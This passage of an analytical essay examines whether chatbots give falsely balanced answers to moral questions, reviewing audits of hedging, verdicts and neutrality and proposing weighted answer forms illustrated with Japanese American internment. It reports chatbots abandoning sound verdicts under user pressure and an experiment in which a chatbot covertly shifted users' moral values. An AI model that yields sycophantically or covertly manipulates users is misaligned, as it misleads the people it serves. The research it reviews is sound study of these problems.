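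OpenAI also has a more commercial reason. Its 2025 Spec considers the question of whether it is better to adopt a dog from a shelter or buy one from a breeder, and rejects a reply that favours adoption because the "overly moralistic tone might alienate those considering breeders for valid reasons". Newspapers that wanted readers from every party had the same motive for balance. A company can reasonably avoid lecturing people who want to buy from a breeder, but correct answers also offend customers, so the number of people a verdict would alienate doesn't show whether the question is open.

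## How chatbots answer settled and open moral questions

Companies have several reasons to train chatbots to list views on sensitive subjects. Finding out how often chatbots do this, and whether they do it on questions with a clearly better answer, requires examining their responses.

A chatbot can answer a moral question in three main ways. Asked whether it was wrong to own slaves, it might say that it was and explain why. It might describe how slaveholders defended themselves and then explain why the defence fails. Or it might set out the defence and the objections without saying which is better. Critics who accuse chatbots of false balance are objecting to the third kind of answer. The second kind resembles the newspaper articles that the Boykoffs thought closest to the science, which mentioned climate sceptics but stressed the human contribution to climate change.

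Some replies fit none of these descriptions because the chatbot refuses, asks for more information or gives practical advice. Researchers have rarely sorted answers in exactly this way, so finding the listing answers in their counts takes some work.

### What forced-choice tests leave out

In 2023 Nino Scherrer and colleagues built MoralChoice, an early test with 687 clear moral scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian in the road, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked 28 language models to choose between two actions in each scenario. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were less certain in the ambiguous ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, add that the answers varied with the wording of the question, especially in ambiguous cases.

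A good adviser would also be firm on clear questions and hesitant on unclear ones. But MoralChoice made models pick one of two actions, so it couldn't show whether they would list several views if users asked the same things as open-ended questions.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether a language model takes a position can depend on whether it is told to. The paper used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that people can agree or disagree with, with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this quiz to language models had added an instruction to pick an option. Without that instruction, the four GPT models gave one usable answer between them in 248 attempts. With it, the two GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 80 per cent of the time, while the GPT-4 models still almost never did.

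The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies, ten from each of ten models. Of these, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only 6 were refusals to answer. Nearly all the replies also included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. A researcher who forced GPT-3.5 to choose would therefore have recorded a firm opinion where an ordinary user would probably have read arguments for both sides. The forced opinions also changed with the wording of the question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view".

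Those models date from before 2024. The quiz does not separate settled questions from open ones, so the results show that lists were common but not that they were misplaced. A newer study found the same gap between forced and free answers on everyday moral problems, though it was smaller.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They put them to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the prompt asked for a verdict and an explanation, the models withheld a verdict in 2 per cent of cases or fewer, in the two versions for which the researchers report a figure. When the researchers supplied only the story, the models withheld one in 21 per cent. The share of replies that blamed only the person telling the story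 fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent.

The 21 per cent figure is an upper limit on the share of listing answers in these quarrels, because it includes replies that asked for more facts or only gave advice. It is also approximate, because another language model sorted the free-text replies, and two people who sorted a sample of 100 agreed on only 66 per cent of them. Still, it is fairly clear that tests that require a verdict make chatbots look more decisive than users will find them.

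### Questions about human rights

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on settled questions in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, because they let the models write freely and chose questions they thought had only one acceptable answer. They drew 23 questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asked each about 205 national and ethnic groups. For example, they asked whether Kurds should have the right to own property.

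The researchers classed a reply as "hedged" if it mentioned an opposing view, whether it gave that view equal weight, played it down or only alluded to it. They classed it as failing to affirm the right if it didn't amount to a yes. Two language models judged every reply, and the researchers counted a fault only if both models found it.

| Model | Groups for which it hedged at least once | Groups for which it failed at least once to affirm a right |
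|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B (a small open model) | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of groups for which a model hedged at least once, not shares of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for about 59 groups, but each group came up in 23 questions, and no group in the study got hedged answers to more than six of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore hedged in between 1 and 7.5 per cent of its answers, and the other models hedged less.

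Most of those hedged answers gave a verdict as well as listing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to affirm a right for only about five groups, and no group in the study had this happen more than three times, so at least three quarters of its hedged answers must have affirmed the right. On these questions, the model that mentioned opposing views most often also affirmed the right most reliably.

No model hedged on whether a group should be free from slavery or torture. The models hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. They also hedged more than average about property, protest and displacement. One model, asked about the right of return for a persecuted minority, answered yes and cited the Universal Declaration. When asked about people from another country, it called the question complex and gave arguments for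 and against, including national security and illegal immigration.

Some of that difference may be legitimate. A government that expelled a minority may claim its members were never citizens, and users learn something true about the dispute when a chatbot explains this. But a government's wish to keep people out isn't a good reason to think they have no right to return, and listing it among the arguments without comment presents it as one.

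Adding "given their history" to the question made every model hedge more. The phrase doesn't change what the group is entitled to, but it can lead the model to discuss past conflicts.

Javed and colleagues conclude that a group's identity affects hedging more than whether the group is stateless or its country is at war, but their evidence for this ranking is weak. They compare the factors using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Identity scores above 0.2, while the other two factors mostly score below 0.1. But V tends to rise with the number of categories, and with 205 groups and about 4,700 answers, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.21. Only the higher identity scores, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.31, are good evidence of an effect.

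These results partly support the idea that chatbots list views when a subject is politically sensitive. The models answered plainly about slavery and torture and hedged on elections, which are a less grave subject, but governments still disagree about who may vote. However, if sensitivity were the whole explanation, conflict should have predicted hedging better than it did.

### Abortion, gay rights and standard dilemmas

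In August 2026, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how newer models answer direct yes-or-no questions in *Confirming Our Biases?* They wrote prompts on ten topics. In each prompt, a user states a belief, asks a question about it and tells the model to answer yes or no with a brief explanation. They gave six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, each prompt ten times.

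The models almost always answered yes or no. The share of replies that did not ranged from 0 to 11 per cent across topics, models and settings, and was usually zero. The main exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights. On abortion, models avoided a direct answer 9.6 per cent of the time when the user only stated a belief, and 2.7 per cent when the user also told them to concentrate on reasons for or against it. Gemini 3 Pro gave most of the indirect replies, while the three open models gave none on any topic.

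Evasive answers about abortion and LGBT rights look alike in the results but mean different things. The abortion question was whether it is "totally justified" or "totally unjustified", and a careful person could reject both. The other question was whether LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life. That question is settled by the test of basic rights, so a model that won't say yes is treating it as open.

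Adas and colleagues suggest that companies may have "hard-coded" models to avoid answering on such subjects. Their experiment can't show this, because a model that had learned from people's ratings would behave the same way. It does show that the evasions cluster by subject, as one would expect if the model responded to the subject rather than to the state of the arguments.

Models also usually chose a side in famous philosophical dilemmas. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave five dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. They first asked each model to analyse the case, then pressed for a decision if it hadn't made one. The answers often began with disclaimers that the dilemma had no agreed solution and that the model had no personal preferences. These delayed a choice but rarely prevented one when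 the prompt required it.

Seven of the eight chatbots said they would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Six said they would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and Gemini said it would. All eight said a husband was justified in stealing a drug that his wife needed to survive and that he couldn't afford. Only Mistral's model declined to choose, and it did so in two of the five dilemmas.

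The trolley cases are open questions by most standards, and philosophers have argued about them for decades, so the disclaimers were accurate here. But users seldom press a chatbot the way Neuman and colleagues did, and someone who stopped at the first reply would often have seen only qualifications and competing theories.

### Neutral descriptions of abuses

Chatbots can also make a moral question seem more evenly balanced than it is by describing an abuse in mild words. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir (2026) had regional experts score the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 subjects in 15 countries. The chatbots scored well for neutrality, with country averages between 3.75 and 4.69 out of 5. They scored somewhat worse for balance, with the lowest average, 3.38, in Peru.

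The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. On West Papua, where separatists have long fought Indonesian rule, chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and left out much of what local reporters and specialists say about abuses by the security forces. They could be similarly vague about caste in India. But several gave detailed accounts of how the police in Egypt entrap and prosecute gay people. Dragomir attributes the difference to documentation, since international organisations have written about Egypt for decades, while much of the reporting on West Papua is local.

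If he is right, some vague answers come from limited information rather than reluctance to judge, and a rule about verdicts wouldn't improve them. The study's scoring can't settle this because it defined neutrality as avoiding normative language. A chatbot that called caste discrimination unjust would have lost marks, so a chatbot could score high and still give falsely balanced answers.

*When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a study in which Mehmeti and her colleagues asked ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice 100 questions about Kosovo, the Balkan wars and other territorial disputes. Most answers were broadly accurate. Alice refused or changed the subject most often, and when the researchers asked the same questions from six Balkan countries, it refused outright in some of them. Mehmeti mentions "What happened in Srebrenica?" as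 a question that people now ask chatbots, but she gives no separate result for it. It would be a good test for false balance, because international courts have ruled that the 1995 massacre of Bosnian Muslims there was genocide. A chatbot that lists this as one view among several gives false balance to a fact, before it makes any moral judgment. The study's main finding is about inaccuracy and evasion, not false balance.

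In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles and write new ones on the same subjects. Six readers rated every version without knowing who had written it. The researchers report that GPT-4o made articles more neutral, and argue that this can harm coverage of human rights by removing the voices of the people affected.

Their figures only weakly support the second claim. On a scale from −3 to 3, editing moved articles hostile to a racial minority 0.75 points towards neutral, and supportive ones only 0.125 points towards neutral. Neither change was statistically significant, as one would expect with so few articles and readers. If the pattern is real, the editing did more to tone down hostility than to weaken support. But the newspapers that preferred "harsh" to "torture" also thought they were being careful, and an editing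 tool designed to make tone more neutral would push reporters towards similarly mild wording.

### Three answers that became news

Most public complaints about false balance in chatbots come from a few answers that people posted, and those answers don't all have the same fault.

In August 2023 Gizmodo reported that Google's experimental AI search had answered the query "benefits of slavery" with a list that included the claim that enslaved people had learned useful trades. The answer gave only one side, so it was not a listing answer in the sense used here. The system supplied what the user asked for without questioning the request. Google reportedly stopped showing an AI summary for that search. This removed the bad answer without producing a good one, though the ordinary search results were probably enough in this case.

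In February 2024 the statistician Nate Silver posted a reply in which Google's Gemini said it was not possible to say definitively whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had harmed society more. This is the clearest of the three examples, because no informed person thinks the memes did more harm. Later that month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that some of Gemini's answers were unacceptable and promised new product guidelines and more testing before release.

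In 2025, the LGBT advocacy group GLAAD complained that Meta's new Llama 4 model treated conversion therapy as a subject with two legitimate sides. An answer that listed both sides would have followed Meta's stated aim of presenting both sides of contentious issues. This complaint best fits the charge of false balance, because the question is settled and parents might act on the answer.

A screenshot shows that a chatbot gave a reply once, but not how often it does so, because people post the worst answers they see and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. The audits are better evidence of frequency, and on slavery they suggest that later models answer plainly.

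### Too decisive, and too easily moved

Some studies find the opposite fault. *MillStone* (2025) measured how far models took one side on controversial issues, and on some they were close to unanimous. On average, 98.9 per cent of their answers favoured medical aid in dying and 0.7 per cent opposed it. The models opposed the death penalty 82 per cent of the time and favoured vegetarianism every time.

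OpenAI's own rules name euthanasia as a question on which its models should not take a stance. The models' support for vegetarianism is just as awkward, since philosophers are almost evenly split on whether eating meat is wrong. It is also surprising if models simply learn the opinions of the people who rate them, most of whom presumably eat meat. But someone can favour vegetarianism for health or climate reasons without thinking that meat-eaters do wrong, so the result may be less dramatic than it looks. These figures come from a list of issues on which the models agreed with one another, so they can't show how one-sided models are in general. Almost no answers on these issues were neutral, and it is unclear whether a user who asked casually would have got the same reply.

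Everyday quarrels give clearer evidence that models judge too quickly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote their Reddit stories without changing the events. The models changed their verdicts 24.3 per cent of the time when a story was told in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, against 7.5 per cent when the researchers altered a trivial detail. Verdicts were much more stable in clear cases. Across all the rewritten stories, the models changed only 8.9 per cent of verdicts that the other person was at fault, but 54 per cent of verdicts that nobody was.

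Models are steadier where the case is clearer, as they should be. In unclear cases, they often give a confident judgment that would have gone the other way if the user had told the story differently. A list of considerations would serve that user better than a verdict. Models that reason at length before answering still changed their verdicts in 19.4 per cent of the comparisons.

Models may also abandon a correct verdict when users push them. Adas and colleagues told models to concentrate on reasons that supported or challenged the user's stated belief. A model that ignored the instruction would match its direction 50 per cent of the time, and one that always followed it would score 100. The models scored 78.5 on abortion and 63.1 on equal rights for LGBT people. The weakness isn't confined to moral questions, since they also scored 75 on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.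 When the user only stated a belief, the scores on abortion and LGBT rights fell to 50.8 and 56.4.

Kim and Flanigan think models are worse at telling good pressure from bad on moral questions than on factual ones. They gave nine models two-option questions, then added that experts, or most people, favoured one option. On factual questions, the models corrected a wrong answer 40.2 per cent of the time when the hint pointed to the right one, and gave up a right answer 31.8 per cent of the time when the hint pointed to the wrong one. On moral questions the two figures were almost equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. They conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

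A simpler explanation is that the models' moral answers had no connection with the answer key. Before any pressure, they matched it only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If so, "right" and "wrong" were effectively random labels, and pressure in either direction would work equally well. Even GPT-4o, a capable model, scored only 48.6 per cent, which suggests a problem with the questions or their format. The experiment is still good evidence that some models give way easily on moral questions. When the hint pointed away from answers that matched the key, GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2 per cent of them, while GPT-4o changed only 13.1 per cent.

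A chatbot that gives in when a user disagrees can mislead him just as a list of opposing views can. Suppose a chatbot objects to conversion therapy, then drops its objection when a father says that most people in his church favour it. Its first answer was sound, and the change implies that the question is more open than it is.

### Which moral questions the charge fits

The charge of false balance doesn't fit recently tested models' answers on slavery. It doesn't fit their answers on early abortion either, because that question is open and listing the competing views is accurate. Models asked for a plain yes or no on abortion also usually gave one. On eating meat, the available evidence suggests the opposite problem, that the answers are too one-sided.

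The charge of false balance fits best where one answer is clearly better but people with political influence still defend the other, as with an expelled minority's right to return home or equal rights for gay people. Even in such cases, the tested models listed views when they should have given an answer in only a small share of responses. That share is uncertain for users who ask in their own words, because Adas and colleagues required a yes or no, and Javed and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions.

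Conversion therapy for a child should be the central case, but none of these audits covered it, so the evidence is mainly GLAAD's complaint about one company's model. The newest models audited date from late 2025, and OpenAI has revised its rules since then. A useful audit would ask about conversion therapy in free text many times, count the replies that gave no verdict, and vary whether the person asking was a student or a parent.

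## How a chatbot can report moral disagreement without implying parity

A chatbot can describe a weak moral view without making it look as strong as its rival. Newspapers did something similar when they quoted climate sceptics but stressed the human contribution to warming. A chatbot's developer may still prefer a plain list of views, because any other kind of answer seems to take a side.

### Why a list isn't neutral either

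Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, argue that no answer to a political question can be fully neutral. Moderate views are political positions too, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Language models add to the problem because people with opinions wrote the text the models learn from and chose the answers that training rewards. Even a model that was neutral on average could give a slanted reply in a particular conversation.

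"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describes eight ways developers could get closer to it.

| Technique | What the chatbot or its developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | Gives a related reply that doesn't answer the question | Confuses users |
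| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels a biased reply as biased | The reply can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Answers everybody in the same way | Rules out personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own leanings | Reinforces them |
| System transparency | Publishes what is known about a model's leanings | Leaves the leanings in place |
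| Neutrality through diversity | Offers many systems with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers |

An answer that lists opposing moral views is an attempt at reasonable pluralism. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting such views equally can lead users to think the less credible ones are just as valid. Perfect neutrality is impossible, but that is no argument against lists, since a list might be the closest anyone can get.

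Their treatment of human rights is more useful here. They decided that a model needs none of the eight techniques for questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration and should just answer. They then asked models for opinions on 48 statements drawn from the Declaration. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8 per cent of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o also classified the replies, and humans who checked a small sample agreed with it only 75 per cent of the time. Newer models hedged far less in the human rights audit by Javed and colleagues, which asked yes-or-no questions.

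### Four alternatives to a list

The simplest alternative is for the chatbot to say which answer is better and why, without suggesting that another is nearly as good. This suits questions on which mentioning a rival view would only distract the user, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Chatbots already answer some questions this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several systems on Nazism and found that none refused to answer and all condemned it, even when the user seemed sympathetic.

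A verdict with reasons works less well for users who have already heard the other side. Suppose a father has read a glowing account of conversion therapy by someone who went through it. If the reply ignores such accounts, he may decide that the chatbot doesn't know about them.

If a man asks a chatbot about trying to change his sexual orientation, a verdict followed by the strongest opposing case and why it fails would serve him better than an answer that presents both sides as equal. The chatbot could say that some people report having changed, but that a review by the American Psychological Association found such attempts unlikely to work and sometimes harmful. Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on digital peacebuilding, describes a similar ideal in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025). Peacebuilders call it multi-partiality, which means engaging all sides fairly without necessarily treating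 them as morally equivalent.

Research on persuasion gives this form some support. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found that a message that raises the opposing case and refutes it is more persuasive than a one-sided message. A message that raises the opposing case without answering it is less persuasive than a one-sided message, and a listing answer leaves both cases unanswered. But O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices and found small effects, with a typical correlation of about 0.10. The form that works better on average can also do worse in a particular case. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a refutation to add much persuasion. Its main value is showing users what the chatbot has taken into account.

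Neil Levy thinks a view gains credibility from being included, and refuting the view doesn't remove that credibility. A chatbot can reduce it by saying why it mentions the view, for example "You may hear this from clinics that sell the treatment." The user then knows the chatbot included the view because people encounter it, and has no reason to take its inclusion as a sign of merit. This approach fails badly when the chatbot refutes a weak version of the opposing argument, because a user who later hears the strong version will wonder what else the chatbot left out.

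In climate news, a weight-of-evidence statement can more than make up for the harm of a falsely balanced article. A moral version can express degrees of support. It has to cover both who holds each view and how well the arguments support it, since a popular view can have weak arguments behind it. On conversion therapy, a chatbot could write, "Some parents and religious groups support it, but the evidence that it works is poor and the evidence of harm is a strong reason against it."

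This form suits questions on which one answer looks better but not clearly enough for a verdict. A chatbot could say that the arguments mostly favour one side and name the consideration that keeps the question open. Its weakness is that no moral equivalent of the IPCC exists to weigh the arguments, so the chatbot has to rely on its own judgment of them. Phrases such as "most ethicists agree" hide this reliance and can replace weighing the arguments with counting who holds each view.

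A chatbot can also separate the disputed facts from the disputed values. Parents who consider conversion therapy may believe that it works, that homosexuality is wrong, or both. The chatbot can tell them that the evidence is against the first belief, whatever they think about the second. It can also give a conditional judgment: "If you want your son to be safe, this treatment is a bad choice." This may persuade a parent who would reject the chatbot's moral views.

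Conditional verdicts become absurd when one of the values is indefensible. "If you think enslaved people's freedom matters, slavery was wrong" is true, but it makes caring about their freedom sound optional. Ending with "it depends on your values" has a similar problem, because a user could infer that all the values mentioned are equally good. Some words, such as "torture", also describe and judge at the same time, and a chatbot that replaced them with milder ones would repeat the newspapers' mistake.

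### Was it wrong to intern Japanese Americans in 1942?

President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. According to the National Archives' *Executive Order 9066*, the order named no ethnic group, but the army used it to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, in many cases on 48 hours' notice. The government confined about 122,000 men, women and children in remote camps, nearly 70,000 of them American citizens. It brought no charges against them, and they could not appeal. Lobbyists from western states, many representing economic competitors or nativist groups, had pressed for the removal. Justice Department officials had raised constitutional and ethical objections, but the Supreme Court later upheld the government's actions.

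In August 1988 Congress apologised on behalf of the nation for interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In a statement now in the U.S. Code, it called the policy "a grave injustice" carried out without adequate security reasons, and attributed it largely to racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. The commission that had investigated the policy documented no acts of espionage or sabotage. The 1988 law also granted $20,000 to each living survivor, and 82,219 people received payments from 1990, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *30 Years Ago* (2018). In the 1980s courts vacated the convictions of people who had resisted the policy, and in 2018 the Supreme Court repudiated its best-known ruling on it, *Korematsu v. United States*, according to PolicyRisk.

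The test of basic rights and the state of the arguments both settle the question. The case for internment relied on a danger the government couldn't substantiate, and it gave almost no weight to the people who were locked up. A chatbot could still give the listing answer below without saying anything false about what people have argued.

| Sentence in the listing answer | Effect on implied parity |
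|---|---|
| The internment of Japanese Americans remains a complex and debated subject. | Creates it, by presenting the question as open before giving any argument |
| Supporters argued that the government had to protect the West Coast from espionage and sabotage after Pearl Harbor. | Creates it, because the user isn't told that investigators documented neither |
| Critics argue that the policy violated civil liberties and stemmed from racial prejudice. | Creates it, by attributing the official finding of a commission and Congress to "critics" |
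| Whether it was justified depends on how one weighs national security against individual rights. | Creates it most strongly, by assuming that the camps made the country safer and leaving only a choice between values |

The last sentence makes the answer sound thoughtful, and it would be reasonable if internment had improved security while reducing liberty. But there is no evidence that it improved security, so the sentence leads the user to weigh a loss of liberty against an unsupported benefit.

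A bare verdict, such as "Yes, it was wrong," removes any implied parity. But it gives a user who doubts it nothing to check, and a chatbot could be just as brief when giving a wrong answer to another question.

| Sentence in the weighted answer | Effect on implied parity |
|---|---|
| Yes, it was wrong. | Removes it, by giving the verdict that the user asked for |
| The government forced about 122,000 people of Japanese ancestry into camps without charging them, and nearly 70,000 of them were American citizens. | Has little direct effect, but lets the user check the verdict |
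| Supporters said the country couldn't risk spying or sabotage after Pearl Harbor, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government. | Creates some, because a respected court lends the view credibility |
| That defence fails, because officials had no adequate security reason for confining a whole population, and a later federal commission documented no spying or sabotage. | Removes it, by saying what is wrong with the defence |
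| Justice Department officials objected at the time, so the case against internment doesn't depend on hindsight. | Removes it, by answering the best remaining excuse |
| In 1988 Congress apologised and blamed the policy largely on racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and failed leadership. | Removes it, by showing where official judgment now stands and why |
| How much blame individual officials deserve is a harder question. | Keeps doubt for a narrower question that deserves it |

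These labels are predictions based on the earlier accounts of implied parity, and no one has tested the sentences on readers. Without the opening verdict and the two sentences that answer the defence, the weighted answer would set a Supreme Court ruling against an apology from Congress, and a reader might conclude that American institutions had never settled the question.

Congress's 1988 apology for the internment of Japanese Americans is weaker moral evidence than it looks. In March 1942 Congress made it a crime to disobey the removal orders, so if its endorsement settled moral questions, internment would have been right in 1942 and wrong in 1988. The apology still belongs in a chatbot's answer because Congress gave reasons that readers can examine.

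A chatbot's choice of words matters as much as the structure of its answer. When the US Army removed and detained Japanese Americans during World War II, it spoke of "evacuation" and "relocation centers", which sound like protective measures. A chatbot that adopted those words could say clearly that the policy was wrong and still leave the user unsure why. "Internment" is a fairly mild word for locking up citizens too, and the National Archives also uses "incarceration".

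### Why the same form misleads about meat

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the chatbot replies in the same form:

"Yes, it is wrong. Meat-eaters say that animals lack the self-awareness that would make killing them wrong. That defence fails because newborn babies lack self-awareness too."

This looks as careful as the weighted answer about internment. But defenders of eating meat can reply, for instance, that a baby will normally become self-aware, and that it belongs to a species whose members usually are. Critics of eating meat have answers to those replies too. By saying "that defence fails", the chatbot would present an unfinished argument as settled. A user who didn't know the philosophical debate would come away more confident than most of its participants are.

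The opposite answer is just as easy to write. The chatbot could say that eating meat isn't wrong, and that the appeal to animal suffering fails because it would oblige people to stop wolves from hunting deer. People can object to that argument, but the chatbot can make it without saying anything false or ignoring anyone without giving a reason. To defend internment, it would have to invent a security threat or leave out what happened to the prisoners. A developer can easily check whether a question is settled by trying to write the opposite answer, though this only works if the person writing it is willing to do it well.

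A good answer about whether it is wrong to eat meat would set out the arguments and then say that they are closely matched: "Philosophers who have thought hard about this are almost evenly split, and neither side is making an obvious mistake." The chatbot has then stated parity as a claim it could defend, so the user doesn't have to infer it. The answer can still be firmer about part of the question, such as factory farming.

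The balanced replies that Stray and colleagues tested ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. That sentence was usually fair for the divisive political issues in their study. But if a chatbot learned to add it to every answer about a moral question, it would end up stating parity between positions that aren't equally well supported, where the list alone would only have implied it.

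### One system and very many people

The case for listing competing views even on settled questions begins with the number of people a chatbot reaches. If a thousand people each ask a different friend for moral advice, some of the advice will be bad, but the mistakes will differ, and people can compare the answers. If they all ask one chatbot and it is mistaken, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Slachmuijlder notes that in early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg expected a single AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year.

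Chatbots can also change how people think about morality in general. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

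Users may not notice when a chatbot shifts their moral judgments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and other scenarios with a control chatbot. Only the conversations with the persuasive chatbot changed their judgments, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realize that it was meant to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

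A partial answer is that lists of views reach as many people as verdicts do. Scale therefore multiplies the harm of a bad list too, and doesn't by itself raise the bar for giving a verdict under the error-cost rule. The experiments also used chatbots that argued for one theory through 20 dilemmas or were told to change people's minds. They are good evidence against doing that on open questions, but much weaker evidence against giving a plain answer about internment.

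This reply is weak if mistaken verdicts become harder to correct as more people hear them. A chatbot that wrongly presents opposing views as equals still leaves some users with the right view, who can argue with the rest, whereas one that gives a wrong verdict may leave few. Nobody elected the company to decide which questions are settled, and users usually can't see how it decides.

### More uniform moral opinion

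Even if a chatbot were usually right, it would be worrying for it to give everyone the same moral answers. Moral improvement has often started with people nearly everyone thought were wrong. A chatbot trained on the newspapers of the 1890s might have told millions of readers that lynching was unlawful but that its victims were mostly guilty. If it had listed different views instead, some of those readers would at least have come across Ida B. Wells, who disputed this.

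Competition between chatbots may not help much. Fisher and colleagues' idea of neutrality through diversity requires systems that differ, and they found that most current models leaned the same way. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites research that found the outputs of different model families becoming more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a loop in which models reproduce the most common patterns in human writing, people absorb those patterns, and models then learn from what people write.

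Philosophers are more divided on this subject than the warnings suggest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines objections to using one algorithm for every decision of a kind, such as hiring or lending. It finds little reason to think that this practice makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. It also finds that considerations about people's agency count both for and against the practice. It takes more seriously the objection that relying on one algorithm has informational drawbacks. Similarly, if everybody acts on the same moral advice, fewer people try the alternatives, and a mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

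Uniform moral opinion is bad only where the lost variety was worth having. Nothing would be lost if everyone thought slavery wrong. Chatbot verdicts that made opinion uniform on eating meat or abortion would do damage, but a chatbot that gave verdicts only on settled questions would avoid this. Listing views can also make opinion uniform, since a billion people may read the same two views and never hear of a third. A weighted answer preserves some variety by including the best opposing case, so that readers who disagree can see which step they reject.

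Dissent matters most when nearly everybody thinks a question is settled, and chatbots would give verdicts on exactly those questions. In Wells's time, a chatbot's verdict would have been that her case "fails". Including the opposing case helps only if the chatbot describes it accurately, and a model that had learned from her opponents might not. This risk is the strongest reason for restraint. It supports requiring checkable facts in every weighted answer, since Wells won converts with facts, and letting outsiders inspect the list of questions that a company treats as settled.

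### Whether users reason better from arguments

A person who works through the arguments may understand the answer better than a person who is given it, and can apply the reasons to the next case. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues argue for a general version of this idea, called evaluative AI, in which systems present competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each instead of a single recommendation. A chatbot that applied this approach to moral questions would list the arguments and leave the verdict to users.

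An experiment on moral advice strengthens the argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people about the footbridge version of the trolley dilemma after they had read advice for or against pushing the man. Only some of the advice included an argument.

| Advice from ChatGPT | Thought pushing right after advice in favour | Thought pushing right after advice against |
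|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no significant difference. Advice from a supposed human moral adviser worked the same way. If users take the conclusion and disregard the reasons, adding reasons to a verdict does little for their thinking, and withholding the verdict may be the only way to make them reason. Some people also defer readily. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, although participants generally didn't treat it as a final authority.

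Withholding the verdict doesn't guarantee better reasoning. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that showed people evidence for and against their options. They made no better decisions than people who had other kinds of AI support or none at all. A user can also reason well from a list of considerations and still reach a bad answer if the list contains a false premise, such as the claim that internment had security benefits.

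Neither experiment tested settled moral questions. The trolley case is a hard dilemma, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that people readily take any advice that relieves them of it. The evaluative AI experiment measured decisions with a better or worse outcome, so we may learn little from it about moral understanding. Users who receive a weighted answer may learn the verdict and forget the rest.

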